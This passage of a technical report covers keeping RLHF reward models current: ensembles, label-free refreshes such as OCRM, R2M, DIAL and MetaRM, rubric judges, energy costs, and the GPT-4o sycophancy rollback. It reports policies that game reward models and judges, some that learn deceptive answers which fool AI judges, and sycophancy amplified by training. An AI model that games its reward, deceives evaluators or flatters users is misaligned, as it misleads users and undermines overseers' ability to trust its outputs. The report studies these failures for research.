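None of these experiments shows which method makes the best use of a fixed computing budget. Coste and colleagues, for example, compared five reward models with a single model of the same size, but the computing used for the five could have gone into one larger model. The Olmo 3 figures can still be used to estimate how many ordinary updates each method would need to replace.

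The energy saved by postponing an update depends on where policy training starts at each update. If the developer restarts the policy from the supervised model, which worked best on AlpacaFarm, every update repeats all of policy training. If the developer continues training the existing policy, postponing an update saves only the energy used to train the reward model. The table is based on assumed values of 441 kWh to train one reward model, 31 kWh for it to score the rollouts, and 4,343 kWh for the rest of policy training.

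| Method | Extra energy per update | Updates to replace if the policy restarts | Updates to replace if it continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five | 1,888 kWh | 1.4 | 7.0 |
| WARM with five models | 1,764 kWh | 1.4 | 5.0 |
| REFORM, without the search | 485 kWh | 1.1 | 2.1 |

When the policy restarts, a modest gain in durability would offset the extra energy used by any of these methods, provided the policy runs stay the same length. When it continues, an ensemble of five would have to last as long as seven ordinary reward models used in succession, and no experiment described here shows that much improvement. In the restart case, WARM uses only slightly less energy than an ensemble, because scoring uses little energy compared with training. Its main advantage there is lower memory use.

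### Why durability does not help with preference drift

All these methods make fuller or more careful use of existing human labels. In the medicine-dose example, five reward models trained before the rule changed would all give a clearly higher score to referring the user to a pharmacist. Afrin and Shihab's proof applies here too, because a change in what people want alters the true quality of the answers without changing the models' scores or the differences between them.

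Averaging the five models' weights would keep the preference for referrals. REFORM could strengthen that preference, because each new pair copies its label from an old one. Active learning can't collect labels that reflect a rule nobody has made yet. A tight KL limit would keep the policy close to a model that also refers users to a pharmacist. A disagreement penalty might lower the score of a direct answer if such answers were rare in the training data and the models differed about them.

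## Refreshing a reward model without new human labels

A refresh updates the reward model's weights after policy training has begun, to suit the answers the policy now produces. Durability techniques, by contrast, set the weights before policy training begins. A refresh uses only the human labels the developer already has, which saves the cost of new labels and the weeks of waiting for them.

A refresh can use the old preference pairs and the current policy, including its answers, their probabilities and the policy's internal calculations. This can make better use of the preferences expressed in the old labels, but it adds no human judgements of the new answers. A refresh, like an ensemble, therefore can't show whether people would like something that the old pairs hardly cover, such as answers written as lists.

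### Importance weighting

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* retrains the reward model on the old pairs and gives more weight to those the current policy would be likely to write. The method is called OCRM. Its weights come from comparing how likely a labelled pair is under the old policy and under the current one. The probability of seeing a particular pair is

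$$P(\text{pair}) = p(x)\;\pi(y_w|x)\;\pi(y_l|x)\;P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability of the prompt, and the next two terms are the probabilities that the policy writes the preferred and the rejected answer. The last term is the probability that a labeller makes this choice. Multiplying each old pair's loss by the ratio of its new probability to its old one gives, on average, the loss on the current policy's pairs. The prompt and the labeller's choice do not depend on the policy, so they cancel:

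$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(y_w|x)\;\pi_{\text{now}}(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_w|x)\;\pi_{\text{old}}(y_l|x)}$$

For example, suppose one old pair contains two long summaries. The current policy is twice as likely as the old one to write the first and three times as likely to write the second, so the pair's weight is 6. Another pair contains two short summaries, each half as likely as before, so its weight is 0.25.

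Suppose a reward model is too simple to fit both pairs. Version A has a loss of 1.31 on the long pair and 0.31 on the short one, and version B has the reverse. Both average 0.81 without weights, but with weights A averages 3.97 and B averages 1.09, so training favours B, which is more accurate on the long answers the policy now writes. The weights would matter much less if the reward model could fit every pair well.

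### When the policies barely overlap

The weights become unreliable as the policy changes, because an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens. If the current policy is 10% more likely to write each token of a 50-token answer, it is about 117 times as likely to write the whole answer. A pair of such answers has a weight of about 13,800, the product of the two ratios.

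A common measure of how much data remains after weighting is the effective number of pairs:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2}$$

If one pair in 10,000 has a weight of 13,800 and the rest have a weight of 1, the effective number of pairs is about three. A labelling mistake on that one pair could dominate the refresh. The paper's error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight, so if that weight doubles, keeping the same bound requires roughly four times as many labelled pairs.

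Weighting also can't add answers that are missing from the old data. At a KL divergence of 10 nats, a typical answer from the current policy is about 22,000 times as likely as it was under the old policy, so the old pairs will contain few answers like it.

To keep the weights stable in their language model experiments, the researchers raised them to the power of 0.001, which turns a weight of 13,800 into about 1.01. A second adjustment brought large weights even closer to 1. As a result, OCRM treated the old pairs almost equally.

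### How well OCRM worked

The main experiments used Reddit summaries and a gold model that labelled 278,496 pairs. The researchers retrained the reward model after every 100,000 answers the policy generated. With a 1-billion-parameter policy and three random seeds, the win rate against human-written summaries averaged 73.6% after two refreshes, compared with 62.9% for ordinary training of the same length. The gain on short chatbot tasks was only about three percentage points. When GPT-4.1 nano, a small commercial language model, supplied the labels and judged the results, the win rate on summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

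Much of this improvement probably came from a change to the KL penalty rather than from the weights. At each refresh, OCRM also makes the latest policy the new reference for the penalty, which lets the policy move further from its starting point. In a separate comparison with one run per method, the win rate was 59.6% for ordinary training, 67.5% when only the KL reference changed, and 71.7% for the full method, so about two-thirds of the gain came with the new reference alone. None of the reported comparisons retrains the reward model with exactly equal weights, which would separate the effect of weighting from that of retraining.

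Better evidence for the weights comes from a toy problem, where the researchers used them at full strength. The reward model was a tiny network that could not fit the whole reward function. Ordinary training stalled, while a policy trained with OCRM came close to the best possible reward in three stages.

Retraining the reward model after every 100,000 answers produced better policies than retraining it after every 50,000 or 25,000. The researchers suggest this is because each retraining also reset the part of the training system that predicts the policy's average score, and its predictions were poor for roughly the next 20,000 answers.

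On eight A100 GPUs, two refreshes lengthened training from 549 to 653 minutes, or 19%. In each refresh, calculating the weights took about 10 minutes and retraining the reward model took about 42. The developer must also know the old policy's probabilities for every labelled answer, which rules out pairs collected from unknown models.

### R2M

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* adjusts the reward model at every step of policy training. An ordinary reward model's final layer, the scoring head, uses only the model's own internal numbers. The paper's method, R2M, also uses the policy's hidden states, the numbers that the policy's last layer computes for each token. A small added cross-attention module combines the two sets of numbers.

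R2M trains only this module and the scoring head. At first the combined numbers depend almost entirely on the reward model, but by the end of training the policy's hidden states supply 30–40% of them.

R2M creates the preference pairs used to train the module. For each dialogue prompt, the policy generates eight answers. R2M labels the highest-scoring answer as preferred and the lowest-scoring as rejected, then applies the Bradley-Terry loss. A second loss spreads the eight scores further apart because they tend to bunch together late in training.

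R2M can reinforce the reward model's mistakes. If the reward model wrongly scores a padded answer 4 and a concise one 1, R2M trains it to prefer padding even more. Only information in the policy's hidden states could counter the error. To test whether the hidden states contain such information, the researchers sorted answers by hand into those that exploited the reward model and those that did not. The average similarity of the hidden states was 0.67 and 0.75 within the two groups, but only 0.45 between them. The policy's internal state therefore differs when it exploits the reward model, although R2M has no label to identify which state corresponds to exploitation.

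The main test used AlpacaEval 2, a set of chat prompts with an AI judge. The policy was Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and the table gives its length-adjusted win rate.

| Reward model during policy training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 28.4% |
| Given extra training on labelled pairs beforehand | 30.5% |
| Scoring head updated, without hidden states | 31.0% |
| R2M with random noise instead of hidden states | 25.4% |
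| R2M | 34.5% |

The noise result suggests that the hidden states provided useful information. R2M's answers were 8% shorter than those from training with a fixed reward model, so extra length does not explain the gain. On held-out preference pairs, the reward model's accuracy rose from 72.3% to 78.6%, but these pairs came from a fixed dataset, so they do not show how well R2M judged the policy's latest answers.

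R2M also has a theoretical error bound, which is tighter than an ordinary reward model's if the combined numbers resemble an ideal set that reflects what people truly prefer. A developer can't check this condition without knowing those preferences.

In the researchers' measurements, R2M used substantially less memory and time than a full reward model update, because it trains only a small part of the model. With 8-billion-parameter models, the cross-attention module has about 34 million weights, or 0.4% of the reward model. By the earlier rule of thumb, full training takes three units of arithmetic for each answer. R2M takes at most about one, and much less if the developer stores the output of the frozen layers.

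For a model like Olmo 3's Instruct version, passing all the rollouts through the reward model once more would add less than 1% to the energy used for policy training. Sending the hidden states to the reward model, about 4 megabytes for a 512-token answer, could also slow training if the policy and reward model run on different machines. The paper proposes keeping a copy of the cross-attention module beside the policy so that only a short summary has to be sent.

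### DIAL

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) presents DIAL, a method that trains a reward model on labelled old pairs and unlabelled new answers together. It aims to make the reward model represent old and new answers similarly. DIAL trains a critic to distinguish old answers from new ones using the reward model's internal numbers, and trains the reward model to prevent this while still predicting the old labels. If this succeeds, what the reward model learns from the old labels about good and bad answers may also apply to the new ones.

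The method relies on an upper limit for the error on new answers:

$$\text{error}_{\text{new}} \leq \text{error}_{\text{old}} + \frac{K}{2}\,W$$

$W$ is the distance between the two sets of answers, and $K$ caps how sharply scores can change between similar answers. DIAL reduces both $W$ and the error on old pairs. The limit holds only if the same true preferences apply to both sets.

Wu and Choudhury tested DIAL during policy training on XSTest, a set of harmful-sounding questions, some of which a model should answer and some of which it should refuse. After each pass of policy training, they collected the policy's new answers and adapted the reward model to them. Over three random seeds, the policy learned faster and did better on held-out questions than with a fixed reward model. Each question had a correct response, so the test did not need a judge's opinion. It therefore provides little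 evidence about tone or helpfulness, on which people may disagree.

Other experiments in the paper compare DIAL with training on real labels for the new data. A reward model trained on English answers to legal questions chose the preferred answer 60% of the time in Korean. DIAL raised this to 68%, and training on Korean labels raised it to 69%. But for a model trained on short fragments of student arguments and tested on whole essays, DIAL raised the correlation with human scores only from 0.516 to 0.577, while training on labelled essays gave 0.857.

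DIAL closed nearly all of the gap in the Korean case, where the text changed language, but only 18% of it on the essays, where the task became more complex. It may likewise help more when a policy has only changed its style than when it has learned to handle longer or harder tasks.

DIAL trains the critic, the scoring head and a small set of weights added to the language model. With equal numbers of new and old answers, it processes at least twice as much text as ordinary reward model training, and in the policy experiment it repeated this training after every pass. Wu and Choudhury also warn that training against a critic can be unstable.

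### MetaRM

An earlier method starts from the observation that a reward model's scores bunch together as the policy changes. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *MetaRM*, measure how well the scores separate $k$ current answers to one prompt:

$$J = \frac{2}{k^2}\sum_{i<j}\sigma\left(|r_i-r_j|\right)$$

In each training step, MetaRM first changes the reward model's weights temporarily to increase $J$. It then calculates the ordinary loss on old preference pairs using the temporary weights, and applies the resulting correction to the original weights. This is meant to make the reward model learn more from the old pairs that also help it separate current answers. For example, if all the policy's summaries are now well spelled but only some mention a deadline, an old pair about deadlines is more useful than one about spelling.

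The mathematical argument for this is approximate. When the temporary change already raises the preferred response's score relative to the rejected one's in an old pair, the Bradley-Terry loss on that pair shrinks, and so does the correction it produces.

MetaRM is the only one of these methods whose trained policies were evaluated by people. Dou and colleagues used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and repeated the refresh and policy training for several rounds. In each round, people compared the policy's answers to 100 prompts with those of the supervised fine-tuned model. The table shows how often they preferred the trained policy; the other comparisons were ties or losses.

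| Task | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 48% | 63% | 72% | 68% | – |
| Helpfulness | 44% | 65% | 69% | 65% | – |
| Summaries | 54% | 57% | 63% | 77% | 69% |

A fall of four points on only 100 prompts could be due to chance, but the win rate fell in the last round of all three tasks, and GPT-4's judgements showed the same pattern. The fall did not show up in the reward model's scores for the policy, which were still rising in the fourth round of dialogue training, or in its accuracy on the old validation pairs, which was about the same as with ordinary reward model training. Dou and colleagues conclude that developers still need human or GPT-4 evaluations to know when to stop.

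People preferred MetaRM's best round to ordinary RLHF on all three tasks. For helpfulness, they preferred MetaRM in 67% of comparisons and ordinary RLHF in 5%. This comparison favours MetaRM because the researchers chose its best round and the policy had several rounds of training. They did not report results for a policy trained for the same number of rounds without the refresh.

MetaRM updates all the reward model's weights. The paper does not report its running time, but each step adjusts the weights once for current answers and once for old pairs. If the two batches contain the same amount of text, a refresh takes about twice as much computation as ordinary reward model training.

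### Whether a refresh replaces an update

The table compares the methods. The figures for R2M, DIAL and MetaRM are estimates from the number of times each processes the text.

| Method | How researchers judged the trained policy | Computing, relative to ordinary reward model training |
|---|---|---|
| OCRM | Gold model and GPT-4.1 nano | 1.2 times |
| R2M | AI judges | At most about a third, for the same answers |
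| DIAL | Correct answers and refusals | At least twice |
| MetaRM | People and GPT-4 | About twice |

These results support postponing an update with human labels, but not replacing it permanently. None of the policy experiments compared a label-free refresh with an update using new human labels on the same policy's answers. The gains also shrank or reversed in the longest tests. MetaRM's policies got worse after three or four rounds. In a single longer run, OCRM's win rate rose from 71.7% with three training stages to 74.4% with four, then only to 74.9% with five.

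How long a reward model can go without an update depends on how much the policy trains. In the main summarisation experiment, the policy stopped improving after about 100,000 answers with ordinary training, but was still improving at 300,000 with OCRM.

Refreshing a reward model with OCRM, DIAL or MetaRM mostly saves labels and time. It uses at least as much compute as training a reward model on new labels, so it saves energy only if it also lets the developer skip some policy training.

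The Olmo 3 figures give a rough idea of when that would happen. If training a reward model takes 441 kWh, two OCRM refreshes take about 1,090 kWh, while a full update of a model like Instruct takes 4,784 kWh. Adding two refreshes to each training run would therefore save energy overall if at least one run in four then lasted long enough to avoid a full update.

### When a rule change reverses old labels

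All four methods would fail after the medicine-dose rule changed, because they would still treat the old labels favouring referrals to a pharmacist as correct.

In the derivation of OCRM's weights, the probability of the labeller's choice cancels only because it is the same before and after. If people now choose differently, the ratio of the two probabilities stays in the formula, and the developer can't calculate it without new labels.

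OCRM could even strengthen the outdated preference. Suppose the developer instructs the policy to give doses directly, which makes the direct answer eight times as likely and the referral half as likely. At full strength, the old pair would have a weight of 4, so its label saying that the direct answer is worse would count four times as much in training the reward model.

R2M would compare the two answers using the old reward model's scores, mark the referral as preferred and train on that choice. MetaRM would train the reward model to widen the gap between their scores, but its formula uses the absolute difference, so it doesn't specify which answer should score higher. That order would come from the old preference pairs, which favour the referral.

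Wu and Choudhury describe a similar failure for DIAL. Suppose the task is to pick the odd one out, and every labelled example has several fruits and one vegetable. A reward model could learn to pick whatever is not a fruit. If the new examples have several vegetables and one fruit, that rule gives the wrong answer every time, yet the reward model can still make the old and new examples look alike. Wu and Choudhury suggest using more varied new examples, which might help the reward model learn to pick the odd one out. In the medicine example, more varied answers would not help, because the correct preference has changed.

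The developer has to correct the affected labels before refreshing the reward model. OCRM could then give extra weight to the corrected pairs that resemble the policy's current answers.

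## Changing written criteria instead of retraining

Developers can change a rule without retraining a reward model if the scoring model receives the rule as text each time it scores an answer. The scorer can be a general language model, called a judge, and the developer changes the standard by editing its instructions. These may require one overall score or include a rubric, which is a list of separate criteria to check. A third option is a generative reward model, a language model trained to write verdicts based on whatever principles it is given.

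### One rule change under two designs

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, calculate a rubric score as

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, negative for things an answer should avoid, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 if not.

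Before the medicine-dose rule changed, a rubric might have given 5 points for referring the user to a pharmacist, 3 for clear language and −2 for stating a dose. A clear referral would have scored 1.0 and a clear direct answer 0.3. If the developer then rewrote two lines to give 5 points for stating the correct dose and −2 for sending the user elsewhere, the direct answer would score 1.0 and the referral 0.3.

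| Step | Trained reward model | Judge with a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Write the new rule | Needed | Needed |
| Find the old pairs it affects | Needed | Disappears |
| Write new answers that follow it | Often needed | Disappears |
| Collect new labels | Needed | Only a small test set |
| Retrain the reward model | Needed | Disappears |
| Test the new scores | Needed | Needed |
| Retrain the policy | Needed | Needed |
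| Test and release the policy | Needed | Needed |

The main saving is the weeks spent waiting for labels, because policy training, which uses most of the energy, remains.

The developer also has to know what changed and be able to describe it. If public opinion on a topic shifts gradually, new preference pairs can reflect the shift before anyone has described it, while a rubric stays the same until someone edits it.

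### Direct-RLAIF

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model labels preference pairs and a reward model learns from those labels. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) pointed out that this reward model becomes outdated as the policy trains and takes time to replace. They proposed direct-RLAIF, in which an off-the-shelf language model scores every rollout directly.

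The judge's prompt asks for a rating from 1 to 10. The method takes the probability of each possible rating as the judge's next token, rescales these probabilities to add up to one, and calculates the average:

$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i \mid x,y)$$

If the judge assigns one answer a 20% probability of a 6, 50% of a 7 and 30% of an 8, the score is the weighted average, 7.1. If the probabilities for another answer are 40%, 50% and 10%, its score is 6.7. The scores differ even though the most likely rating is 7 for both answers. The method then rescales the score to run from −1 to 1.

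People preferred the direct-RLAIF policy's summaries to those of the supervised fine-tuned model in 74% of comparisons, versus 68% for a policy trained with a reward model that had learned from a judge of the same size. In direct comparisons between these two policies, people chose direct-RLAIF 60% of the time. On helpful dialogue, direct-RLAIF beat its starting policy in 66% of comparisons, even though the judge and the starting policy were the same model.

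Lee and colleagues suggest that direct-RLAIF did better partly because it avoided staleness and partly because copying a judge's preferences into a reward model loses information. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it had no policy trained with a regularly updated reward model. It also didn't test a change of criteria.

Direct scoring can force a developer to use a weaker judge. In ordinary RLAIF, the judge labels each pair once, so using a large model is practical. In direct-RLAIF, the judge must score every rollout, and Lee and colleagues used the smallest model in Google's PaLM 2 family to save compute. When that model labelled summaries, its labels matched human preferences 62.7% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the largest model.

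### Experiments with rubrics and principles

Judges can be more useful when they use rubrics than when they give a single overall rating. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, report relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with doctor-written rubrics, and 7% on a multiple-choice science test. The smaller gain may be the fairer estimate of general improvement, because HealthBench is scored with rubrics too. Rubrics also helped smaller judges match the intended preferences.

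*Autorubric* (2026) describes a small training run in which judging cost only $12 for 50 steps on about 320 prompts. The average rubric score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the prompts to 0.825 in the third, then declined.

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RewardAnything*, came closer to testing a rule change. They wrote 200 principles, such as favouring concise language without jargon, trained an 8-billion-parameter generative reward model on 150 of them and tested it on the other 50. The model ranked pairs of answers correctly 81.9% of the time, compared with 71.3% for its base model and 63.0–71.4% for three ordinary reward models. Four AI models supplied the correct rankings, and two people checked each ranking. Without written reasoning, the new model's accuracy fell to 73.9%, which means that much of its advantage depended on generating extra text.

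Yu and colleagues then trained a policy using one new principle about safety and 2,000 prompts, with no new preference labels. The policy refused slightly fewer harmless requests than before and still refused most harmful ones. This is good evidence that a written principle can replace a reward model update, although the policy still needs training.

The wording of the criteria also matters. Lee and colleagues found that more detailed instructions raised agreement with human judgments of summaries from 76.1% to 77.4%, but adding eight worked examples to those instructions lowered it to 69.8%. Yu and colleagues got better results from principles with clear priorities and structured rules.

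*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) reports that principles a model wrote for itself barely improved its judgements. When filtered to keep only those that had led to correct verdicts, the principles raised accuracy on difficult chat comparisons from 75.9% to 77.8% for one model and from 64.0% to 68.0% for another. The filtering required known answers, so editing text does not entirely remove the need for labels.

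A developer could test an edited rubric on 500 human-labelled pairs for about $650, at the price given earlier. If the judge is right about 80% of the time, the margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points. The test would detect a fall like the one caused by the eight examples, but not a change of one percentage point.

### Judges can be exploited too

Changing the rubric does not remove a judge's biases. Lee and colleagues found that small judges were especially likely to favour an answer because of its position in a pair. They corrected for this by judging each pair in both orders, which doubles the number of judgements.

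Instructions can counter a bias the developer knows about. Yu and colleagues told their model to put factual accuracy above length and presentation, then tested it on pairs in which the wrong answer was longer and more elaborately formatted. It chose correctly 84.4% of the time, compared with 35.3–56.1% for six ordinary reward models.

Policies can also learn to exploit a judge's mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with a reference panel of three leading AI models on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% of the criteria in each domain. The weakest of the five judges they considered, Qwen3-30B-A3B, agreed on only 61.9% of medical criteria.

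At regular checkpoints, the researchers looked at the criteria each judge had newly accepted as met. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of these criteria that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The policy trained on medical questions peaked on HealthBench at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the rejected share stayed at 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science.

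The rubrics and the judges' weights did not change during these runs, so written criteria do not prevent the problems caused by policy shift. A common mistake was to mark a criterion as met when the answer satisfied only one of its two requirements. Splitting such criteria in two might help and would not require retraining the judge.

Even a judge that applies the rubric correctly can reward worse answers if the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud and colleagues found that after medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, panel members preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they did not. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but also longer and less accurate. Adding criteria that penalize errors and padding might fix this, but the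 study did not test it.

A judge that reasons before scoring may only make the failure harder to see. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a gold judge to train smaller judges, then used those to train policies. Judges that gave only a score led to ordinary overoptimisation, even when they were given rubrics. Policies trained by reasoning judges earned high scores from the gold judge by writing deceptive answers, which also fooled GPT-4.1 on a public benchmark. A developer who also relied on AI judges for the final tests could have released such a policy.

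### When the provider replaces the judge

If a developer rents a judge from another company, that company may replace the model without notice. The scores then change even though the rubric stays the same, which amounts to a reward model update. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that the choice of judge meaningfully affects the trained policy even with a fixed rubric.

The developer can avoid this by running a fixed copy of a judge whose weights are public. In Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison, this would have reduced accuracy only slightly, since GPT-OSS-120B, which has public weights, came within a percentage point of GPT-5. A developer who must rent a judge can rescore a fixed set of answers before each training run and investigate any change in the scores.

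### The energy break-even

A judge saves the energy of retraining the reward model but may use more energy for every score. The saving is gone after

$$N^{*} = \frac{E_{\text{saved}}}{e_{\text{judge}}-e_{\text{reward model}}}$$

scores, where $e$ is the energy per score. The earlier estimate for training a reward model, based on Olmo 3's DPO stage, was 441 kWh. If a judge uses 1 Wh more per answer, the saving is gone after 441,000 scores.

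The 1 Wh figure is an assumption, but measurements of other tasks suggest a plausible range. In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen 3 32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, used 95 joules on a recent NVIDIA GPU for an average chat answer of 627 tokens and 2,192 joules for a reasoning answer of 7,035 tokens. Including the energy used by the rest of the data centre, with the same factors as for Olmo 3, raises these figures to 0.055 Wh and 1.27 Wh.

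Those measurements come from GPUs kept busy with many requests at once. Olmo 3's rollout generators were far less efficient, using about 6.3 Wh per 1,000 tokens that reached the Instruct trainer. Another estimate comes from Liu and colleagues' runs, where the reasoning judges occupied 32 GPUs for about 120 hours, as many as the policy did. At an assumed 400 watts per GPU, plus overheads, that is about 3,200 kWh, or 0.33–2.6 Wh per score, depending on whether their batch size counts prompts or answers.

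The table treats writing the judgement as the only extra energy, since both kinds of scorer must read the answer.

| Basis for the estimate | Extra energy per score | Scores until the saving is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | 1 Wh | 441,000 |
| Qwen 3 32B, 627 tokens | 0.055 Wh | 8.0 million |
| Qwen 3 32B, 7,035 tokens | 1.27 Wh | 347,000 |
| Olmo 3 generators, 627 tokens | 4.0 Wh | 111,000 |
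| Liu and colleagues' judges | 0.33–2.6 Wh | 170,000–1.4 million |

If Instruct's answers averaged 1,000 tokens, its policy training would need about 564,000 scores. At 1 Wh per score, the judge would use about 564 kWh, which is more than the 441 kWh saved, but the difference is less than 3% of the energy used by a full update. At 4 Wh per score, the judge would use about 2,200 kWh, nearly half as much as a full update.

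The comparison also depends on how often the developer would have retrained the reward model. If the policy is trained monthly and each score takes 1 Wh, the judge would use about 6,800 kWh a year. Updating the reward model monthly would use about 5,300 kWh a year, but updating it once a year would use 441 kWh. A judge that uses this much energy per score is therefore a poor way to save energy if the rules seldom change.

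Developers can reduce a judge's energy use by asking for a score without written reasoning, as in direct-RLAIF. The judge then uses little more energy than a reward model of the same size, apart from the energy needed to read the rubric. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (Yang and Armour, 2026) found that turning on reasoning multiplied energy use by about 3.7 on average. Using a smaller judge also saves energy. *TokenPowerBench* (2025) found that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 used 7.3 times as much energy per token as the 1-billion-parameter version. Either change can make the judge less accurate.

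### Using the criteria without retraining the policy

A developer can skip policy training by applying the criteria to answers when the policy is used. The developer can add the new medicine rule to the policy's instructions, though the policy may not follow them reliably. A judge can also filter the policy's answers, with the same limits as a reward model used as a filter.

At 1 Wh per check, a service with 10,000 messages a day would use 10 kWh a day on checking. At that rate, checking would take about 16 months to use as much energy as one full update of a model like Instruct. With 10 million messages a day, it would take less than 12 hours. A large service might use the judge to respond quickly to an urgent change, then retrain the policy and turn the judge off.

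### Rewards that a program can check

Some tasks need neither a reward model nor a judge. A program can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution, or run generated code against unit tests, which check that the code gives the right output for chosen inputs. Changes in public opinion do not affect whether code passes a test, and the test applies the same rule however much training has changed the policy.

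The tests can still be incomplete, so a policy may learn to pass them with code that fails in cases they don't cover. They also go out of date when the requirements change. If a company decides its software should round prices up instead of down, it must edit the tests and retrain the policy, but it doesn't have to collect preference labels.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes that this approach depends on a verifiable correct answer. A program can check a medicine dose against a reference table, but it can't determine whether the assistant should give the dose or refer the user to a pharmacist, or whether an explanation is considerate.

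Many tasks have both kinds of requirement, so developers can combine the two rewards. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes research in which programs checked closed-form problems and rubrics scored open-ended questions. The combination worked better than either reward alone. The survey also describes rubrics that penalise faulty steps in a mathematical solution, which a check of the final answer would miss. When preferences change in a mixed system, developers need to edit only the rubrics, and the programs' checks of arithmetic and code remain valid.

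## When frequent updates make alignment worse

More frequent updates use more energy, computing time and labels, and an update can also leave the policy worse than it was. The new feedback may measure something other than what people want, the policy may distort the data used to retrain its own reward model, or the developer may have too little time to test each version. Updating less often does not prevent all of these failures.

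### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them when it should not have. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

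The company had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in just under a year, or about one every ten weeks. For each update, it often tested many small training changes separately and then combined them in one model. With the April changes, it aimed to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. They included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

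The new version generally scored well on OpenAI's test sets, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off but did not explicitly report sycophancy, and the release process had no specific test for it. OpenAI released the new version because users had responded well, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

The user trial was poorly suited to detecting the problem because its measures included thumbs ratings. A policy that had learned to earn a thumbs-up through flattery would probably have scored well.

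### What OpenAI knew and what it supposed

OpenAI established that the update made GPT-4o more sycophantic, that training had included the new thumbs signal, and that its tests had missed the problem. It is less certain about the cause. OpenAI's early assessment is that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

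In the shorter account, OpenAI blames too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account reports an experiment that retrained the policy without the thumbs signal, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the problem that signal caused. OpenAI also does not say whether it trained a reward model on the ratings or used them in another way.

Adding a signal could weaken the main one. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and the thumbs signal has the rest, the candid answer leads by 0.4 points. If the main signal's share falls to 60%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2 points, and the policy learns to flatter even though neither signal has changed.

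### How training amplifies a small bias

A slight preference for agreement in the feedback can have a large effect on the policy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse prompts in which the user holds a false belief. Suppose a share $p$ of the starting policy's answers agree with the belief and the rest correct it. At the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective, the share that agree becomes

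$$p' = \frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the agreeing answers and $m_0$ is its average over the correcting ones. Sycophancy therefore increases whenever $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$.

For example, suppose the starting policy agrees 20% of the time and the reward model scores every agreeing answer 0.2 higher than every correcting one. With $\beta$ at 0.1, $m_1$ is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times $m_0$, and the share of agreeing answers rises to 65%. If the starting policy agreed only 0.1% of the time, the share would rise to 0.7%. The bias therefore does the most harm where the policy is already unsure.

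Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions with a user's mistaken belief added. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score. Best-of-N sampling with the same reward models increased sycophancy on those prompts as N grew, and reduced it on the others.

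Thumbs ratings like ChatGPT's may be especially prone to this bias because users rate answers to their own prompts. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that sycophancy is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because a user who holds a false belief may prefer answers that agree with it.

Updating less often would give the developer fewer chances to introduce a bad signal and more time to notice one, but it would not remove the bias, since a larger batch of the same feedback would still favour agreement. A more direct remedy is to subtract a penalty of $\beta\log(m_1/m_0)$ from the reward of answers that agree with a false belief. In the example above, the penalty is 0.2, which returns the share to 20%. The developer would need a reliable way to detect such agreement. The paper supports the penalty with a proof, not a training experiment.

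### Rolling back an update

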